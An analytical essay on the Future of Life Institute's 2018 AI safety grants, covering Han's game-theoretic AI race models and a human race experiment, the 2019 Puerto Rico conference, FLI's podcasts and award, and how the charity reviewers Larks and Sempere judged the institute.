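At a risk of 0.2, a team does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, and both gain if both are unsafe. At 0.6, a team still does better by being unsafe, since it gets 60 instead of 50 against a safe rival and 30 instead of 0 against an unsafe one. But if both teams are unsafe, each gets 30, while each would have gotten 50 if both had been safe. At 0.9, a team with a safe rival does better by being safe too.

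When *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 here, every team does worse if all develop unsafely than if all develop safely. Han and colleagues modelled which behaviour spreads among 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Unsafe play spreads if it earns more than safe play against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which happens when *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe behaviour therefore spreads even though every team would do better if all were safe. With five teams the upper limit rises to 0.94, because a single reckless team is enough to take the prize from the rest.

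Han and colleagues concluded that regulation helps in a short race only between those limits, and that below 0.33 it would hold back useful innovation. But they measure welfare by the teams' average payoff, so a 20% chance of disaster counts as acceptable in exchange for speed. That conclusion would be absurd for a disaster that killed people outside the race, which is the kind FLI worries about.

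The result also depends on the prize disappearing when an unsafe winner has a disaster. If a surviving rival could take the prize instead, a safe team facing an unsafe one at a risk of 0.6 would expect 60 a round, not 0. Recalculating both limits on that assumption shows a dilemma only when the risk is between about 0.58 and 0.59. The model is therefore much better suited to a race in which the first disaster ruins the technology for everyone than to one in which the runner-up takes over.

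Han and colleagues concluded that regulators may need to encourage risk in very long races, where income from each round matters more than the distant prize. With no inspections, an income of 4 to share and a safety cost of 1, two safe teams earn 1 each per round and two unsafe teams earn 2(1 − *p*) each, so both would gain from being unsafe whenever the risk *p* is below 0.5. Yet teams that start safe and then copy their rival's last move prevent unsafe play from spreading once the risk passes 0.25. The gap arises because the payoffs omit the risk of disaster that such a team faces when it turns unsafe in retaliation. Including that risk raises the limit from 0.25 to 0.5 and removes the excess caution in this example.

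In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the idea on people. Paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development each round, with unsafe moves again 1.5 times as fast. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 2019 model, 60% and 90% lie on opposite sides of the 0.78 limit, though the experiment had different payoffs and an uncertain end. Participants chose unsafe development about equally often at 60% and 90%, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. Participants' attitude to risk also did not predict their choices.

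The rival's behavior did matter. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. People made safer choices when they were ahead, but the difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). These results were exploratory, so another team would need to replicate them before a regulator relied on them.

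### What the grants paid for

Han's work is the clearest result of the 2018 grants. *To regulate or not* and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a follow-up on races between unlike competitors, both acknowledge the FLI grant by number. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) then studied incentives, the subject of the grant, in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. They found that punishing unsafe teams can slow them down but can also stifle innovation, while rewarding safe teams can in several scenarios speed up development without making it more dangerous.

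Han had worked on cooperation and commitments before, but he told Conn the grant was a first opportunity to study safety in the AI race explicitly. FLI probably changed what he worked on, and he was still studying safety in the AI race five years after the last grants were due to end.

Hernández-Orallo's grant also created a postdoctoral post at Cambridge. His project studied whether a system that can do many things moderately well is riskier than one that does a few things very well. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* lists FLI as the project's funder and records that John Burden took up the post in July 2020. This was late in the grant period, since the call required all grants to end by August 2021.

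Stone's laboratory is a much weaker case. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey partly from his group, lists FLI as one of the laboratory's eight funders, along with the National Science Foundation, DARPA and Lockheed Martin. The survey covers ways to improve a machine's learning by training it on a sequence of tasks, which has little to do with moral feedback. The laboratory would almost certainly have produced it without FLI. The laboratory's list of funders is also hard to reconcile with FLI's remark that its grantees should be poor candidates for conventional funding.

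Hutter was already working on AGI safety when he applied. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) had surveyed the field, including designs for safe AGI and public policy, two months before the awards. Evans and Ermon had both won FLI grants in 2015. This makes it hard to credit FLI with a whole line of research. The grants could still be worthwhile, since a researcher with a relevant record is a good choice for funding and $200,000 over three years can pay for an assistant who would not otherwise be hired. Open Philanthropy had thought it fairly likely that some of the 2015 projects would have found money elsewhere, and the same must be true for 2018.

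It certainly holds for Dafoe, who had one of the two largest awards. He proposed to study Chinese AI policy, relations between governments and AI companies, ways of verifying agreements on AI, and the properties of AI systems that matter to states. Open Philanthropy gave Yale $299,320 for his research on the politics of advanced AI, and gave Oxford, where he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, about another $430,000. Together, these two grants were more than two and a half times the size of FLI's. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, credits the Oxford grant and five other sources of funding, but not FLI.

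The programme grew into the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. It was still part of the Future of Humanity Institute in early 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI*, and by 2025 it was a separate corporation. It does research and trains people who want to enter the field. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy gave it almost $3 million in general support, nearly eleven times what FLI had awarded Dafoe. FLI backed the programme early, when few others did, but was never its main funder.

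### Puerto Rico, January 2019

Half of the ten grant winners were on the programme of FLI's next conference, Beneficial AGI (Gronlund, *Beneficial AGI 2019*, 2019). It began in Puerto Rico on 2 January 2019 with a workshop for specialists, followed by a broader meeting that ran until 7 January. Speakers included Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Beneficial AGI Participants* (Future of Life Institute, 2019) also lists Daniela Amodei, then a manager at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic.

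The sessions covered the future people wanted from AGI, how to make it safe, and how countries and companies could cooperate on the way. FLI had surveyed participants and built panels around the questions that divided them most, including whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, who or what should be in control, and whether it would be better if AGI were conscious. Evans took part in a debate on whether work on current systems helps or competes with long-term safety research. Dafoe gave an overview of AI governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Cambridge project with Hernández-Orallo, spoke about racing and cooperation.

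On the last morning, the participants voted electronically on which action items should come first, but Gronlund does not report the result. Tegmark wrote the following month that FLI looked forward to launching many initiatives that had emerged from the meeting. Kumar (2019), in *FLI November, 2019 Newsletter*, included the conference among the year's achievements but named no initiatives from it. The 2015 meeting had led to Musk's $10 million and the 2017 meeting to the Asilomar Principles. For several days, the 2019 conference brought together many of the people who would shape the field, but they did not sign a joint statement.

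## Podcasts, awards and the verdicts of charity reviewers

FLI also ran two podcasts. Ariel Conn hosted a monthly show on existential risks, including nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI. In April 2018 Lucas Perry, also of FLI, started the AI Alignment Podcast for people who already knew the basics. Perry's first guest was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley researcher who studied how a machine can work out what people want from what they do. Later guests included philosophers, because building a machine to follow human values raises the question of which values it should follow and whose they should be.

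FLI's annual report lists 20 podcast episodes and 83,000 listens for 2018, nearly three times as many listens as in 2017. That is about 4,000 per episode if most listens were to new episodes. This audience was tiny compared with the 70 million views FLI estimated for *Slaughterbots*, and modest for Conn's show, which any educated person could follow. It may have been plenty for Perry's show, since probably no more than a few hundred people worked full time on technical alignment in 2018, and a few thousand listens could have included most of the field.

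### A map of alignment research

Perry's most useful episodes for researchers were probably the surveys. In April 2019 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gave a two-part overview of technical alignment. In the first part, he described the main research groups and explained where and why they disagreed. The second part covered the approaches, from learning human values to limiting an AI system's side effects and making its reasoning legible.

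Newcomers needed this because the groups disagreed about where to start, and a student who read only one group's papers could easily have missed that another group thought its approach hopeless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted a mathematical theory of agents first. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, wanted to work with existing machine learning and scale up human oversight by amplification, the scheme that Owain Evans's FLI grant was meant to test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, objected that any small loss of alignment in one round of amplification would multiply in later rounds.

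Shah returned in April 2020 with Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI. Their conversation loosely followed a long review of the field that Shah had published in January. The review was better for looking things up, but on the podcast the two could press each other on how likely each approach was to work, which researchers seldom discuss in papers.

That July, Perry interviewed Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, who had just compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. For each, Hubinger asked whether the training objective captured what people want (outer alignment), whether the trained system would pursue that objective (inner alignment), and whether a developer using the proposal could keep up with less careful rivals. FLI published transcripts of these interviews, so researchers could search and quote them.

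### The Future of Life Award

Since 2017 FLI has also given the Future of Life Award, a $50,000 prize for people who averted or reduced a catastrophe and usually received little recognition at the time.

- **2017:** Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that US ships were harassing during the Cuban Missile Crisis.
- **2018:** Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, reported a satellite warning of incoming American missiles in September 1983 as a false alarm, which it was.
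- **2019:** Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, helped persuade the Nixon administration to renounce biological weapons, which opened the way to the international convention banning them.
- **2020:** Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed in 1958 that the world eradicate smallpox, and William Foege, an American epidemiologist, developed the strategy of vaccinating the people around each outbreak, which made eradication feasible with limited vaccine.

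Arkhipov, Petrov and Zhdanov had died before they could receive it.

It is hard to say how much difference the first two made. Historians still argue about how close the submarine's captain came to firing, and Petrov's superiors might have doubted the warning too. The case for Zhdanov and Foege is much stronger, since smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century and has killed almost nobody since 1977.

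Meselson's work was the closest precedent for FLI's, because he was a scientist who got a government to give up a class of weapons. But he had two advantages that FLI lacked with autonomous weapons. He worked largely as an expert advising officials, and the United States had other weapons it considered more useful.

### How Larks judged charities

Larks, a pseudonymous donor with a background in professional investment, was the best-known outside reviewer of AI safety organisations in these years. Every December from 2016, Larks published a very long comparison of the organisations for other donors, and likened the work to a securities analyst's.

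Larks made two comparisons. He set the research that an organisation had produced in the past year against its budget, which gave a rough idea of its average cost-effectiveness. He also divided its reserves by its planned spending for the coming year, to see how urgently it needed money. He was sceptical of charities that wanted much more than about 18 months of spending in the bank. These are some of his figures from December 2020, including the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research group, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which helps university researchers hire staff and buy services:

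| Organisation | Planned spending, 2021 | Reserves | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $6.5 million | $13.4 million | 2.1 |
| CHAI | $2.2 million | $3.9 million | 1.8 |
| GCRI | $0.4 million | $0.6 million | 1.5 |
| BERI | $2.5 million | $2.4 million | 1.0 |

Donors need to know how much good additional money would do, and an average doesn't quite show that. A group may have done excellent work with its first million dollars and have no good use for the next. The reserve figures help only a little in judging this.

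Larks counted papers and mostly left out outreach, partly because he found it hard to work out whom to credit for the large increase in interest in AI safety. He also thought progress would come from persuading AI researchers, and that good technical work persuades them better than popular or political campaigns do.

He was harsher about policy outreach to the general public, which he concluded was "probably negative in expectation". In his view, officials make technical policy in consultation with outside experts, so no useful policy will come before the experts agree. He thought campaigners who push for rules too early might make agreement less likely, because researchers would see them as opponents of progress and treat safety rules as a burden to evade. He gave climate change as an example of a debate that had split into camps.

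That argument counts against *Slaughterbots*, which FLI made for a mass audience. It counts much less against the weapons pledge, which FLI addressed to researchers, and hardly at all against Perry's podcast.

### What Larks wrote about FLI

In 2018 Larks wrote three short paragraphs about FLI. He described the second grant round and said he had not had time to review the institute in detail.

Larks gave his opinion of the grants in his conclusions, which he encoded in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. He did this so that readers could make up their own minds before seeing his choices. He wrote that the year's grants "seem more valuable to me than the previous batch, on average". He still would not give to FLI, because he preferred to evaluate recipients himself "rather than outsourcing this decision".

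In 2019 he discussed the campaign against autonomous weapons. He thought a ban might be good in itself and might also build the institutional capacity to ban other technologies that take control away from humans. But he also pointed readers to Kyle Bogosian's essay opposing the campaign and to a longer discussion by Sterbenz and Trager of how such weapons affect threats between states. He did not say which side he found more convincing. The only research he listed under FLI was Viktoriya Krakovna's report on a machine-learning safety workshop.

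In 2020 Larks called Perry's series "a very good podcast" and mentioned FLI's letter to the European Commission. The research that year consisted of one essay, Anthony Aguirre's post on autonomous weapons. In 2021 he noted the money from Vitalik Buterin. By then FLI had far more money than small donors could give it. Larks also had so many conflicts of interest by then that he told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation he reviewed.

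Larks did not choose FLI in 2018, 2019 or 2020. The decoded conclusions give these plans:

| Review | Where Larks planned to give |
|---|---|
| 2018 | CHAI, GCRI, and individual researchers for work already done |
| 2019 | CHAI, GCRI, Ought and the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2020 | CHAI, the Long-Term Future Fund and probably BERI |

Ought was a San Francisco nonprofit that tested ways of splitting hard questions into small ones. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, and its managers decide who gets them. By giving to it, Larks let others choose the recipients, which he had declined to do with FLI a year earlier. He did so because the fund backed small projects he could not reach himself. FLI had mostly backed professors at well-known universities, whom a donor could find without help.

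### Can a count of papers judge FLI?

I don't think it can, and Larks never seriously tried. His entries for FLI from 2018 to 2020 give no budget or reserves figures, although he published both for most of the independent groups. He also sent drafts to many of the organisations for comment, but his lists for those years don't include FLI.

Larks listed one essay from FLI, which spent about $470,000 in 2020, and four papers from GCRI, which spent about $300,000. He did not calculate spending per publication. FLI would have looked very bad by that standard, but it had not set out to write papers, so the comparison would have been a poor measure of how well it spent the money.

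The bigger distortion is that Larks credited papers to the organisations where their authors worked, so FLI got no credit for research by people it had funded. In 2020, for example, he reviewed a paper by John Burden and José Hernández-Orallo that splits the risk from an AI system into its capability, its generality and how far people control it. That is very close to the subject of Hernández-Orallo's FLI grant, but he listed the paper under Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

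The same review lists two papers by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, another FLI grantee, under Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One proves that an ideal agent must keep trying everything if it is to be certain of eventually finding the best strategy. If its world contains a trap, meaning an action with irreversible consequences, the agent will therefore take that action sooner or later, unless something disables the trap first. In his FLI application, Hutter had named unsafe exploration as a gap in his theory. The second paper offers a partial remedy, an agent that assumes the worst about what it does not know and defers to a human mentor when unsure.

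I don't know how much of this work FLI funded, though Larks could have asked. In 2019 he listed papers that BERI had supported, but warned that he had probably missed some because authors rarely mention such support on the first page.

He also had a better way of judging funders. For the Long-Term Future Fund, he calculated the share of grant money that had gone to projects he would have backed himself, which was 85% in 2021. For Open Philanthropy's fellowships for doctoral students in AI, he looked up what the fellows had published. More than half of the 2018 class had published nothing relevant to AI safety in 2019 or 2020.

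FLI would have done better on that second test. At least four of its ten 2018 grantees (Allan Dafoe, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and Hutter) wrote papers that Larks reviewed in 2019 or 2020. The comparison favors FLI, because established researchers publish more than students. The Anh Han, whose work probably depended most on FLI's money, is not among the four.

Other evaluators were more generous. In 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which combines several evaluators' views to decide its grants, gave FLI $130,000 of the $880,000 in its first round. This was hardly an independent endorsement, since the fund's money originally came from Jaan Tallinn, an FLI co-founder. Larks had a conflict of interest with the fund and did not assess its choices.

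### "Quite funding constrained"

One reader of the 2020 review counted only four of 17 organisations publicly asking for donations and concluded that AI safety did not seem short of money. Another commenter, evidently someone close to FLI, disagreed, writing that FLI was "quite funding constrained", especially in policy research that needs technical knowledge.

As an example, the commenter said Congress had just used the annual defence bill to direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to develop a framework for assessing risks from AI. FLI wanted to connect technical researchers with that effort but lacked the resources. The commenter also said the general idea that AI safety had enough money was potentially dangerous.

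FLI's accounts don't fit the complaint very well. Its net assets at the end of 2020 were about five times what it spent that year. Even at its 2019 rate of spending, they would have lasted 22 months, which is above Larks's rough limit. Some of the money may have been restricted, or FLI may have been planning a large expansion. Contributions had dropped sharply in 2020, and an organisation that hires people on its savings needs some confidence that more money will come in. So the comment makes sense as a statement of what FLI wanted to do, but FLI was not about to run out of money.

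The proposed work was also closer to Larks's idea of good policy than most of what FLI had done, because it would connect technical experts with civil servants who had already been told to write a framework. NIST published the framework as voluntary guidance in January 2023. Buterin's gift had ended FLI's shortage long before then, within months of the comment.

### Sempere's attempt at numbers

In 2021 Nuño Sempere, a forecasting and evaluation researcher, published a set of short evaluations of organisations concerned with the long-term future, including FLI. He started from impact, rather than from papers as Larks had, and tried to set out the questions someone would have to answer before quantifying what each organisation had achieved.

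This suits FLI better in principle, because a campaign or a conference can count for as much as a paper. But the questions are very hard to answer. Valuing the weapons pledge, for instance, requires estimating the chance that it brings a treaty closer, the harm such a treaty would prevent, and FLI's share of the credit. Reasonable people could differ on each by a factor of ten or more, and the errors multiply. Sempere did not produce numerical estimates that would let a donor rank the organisations.

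He got further in a separate study of a narrower question, how the recipients of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 and 2019 grants had done. Larks called the study excellent. FLI's 2018 grants would suit a similar study, since there are only ten and their deadline has long passed.
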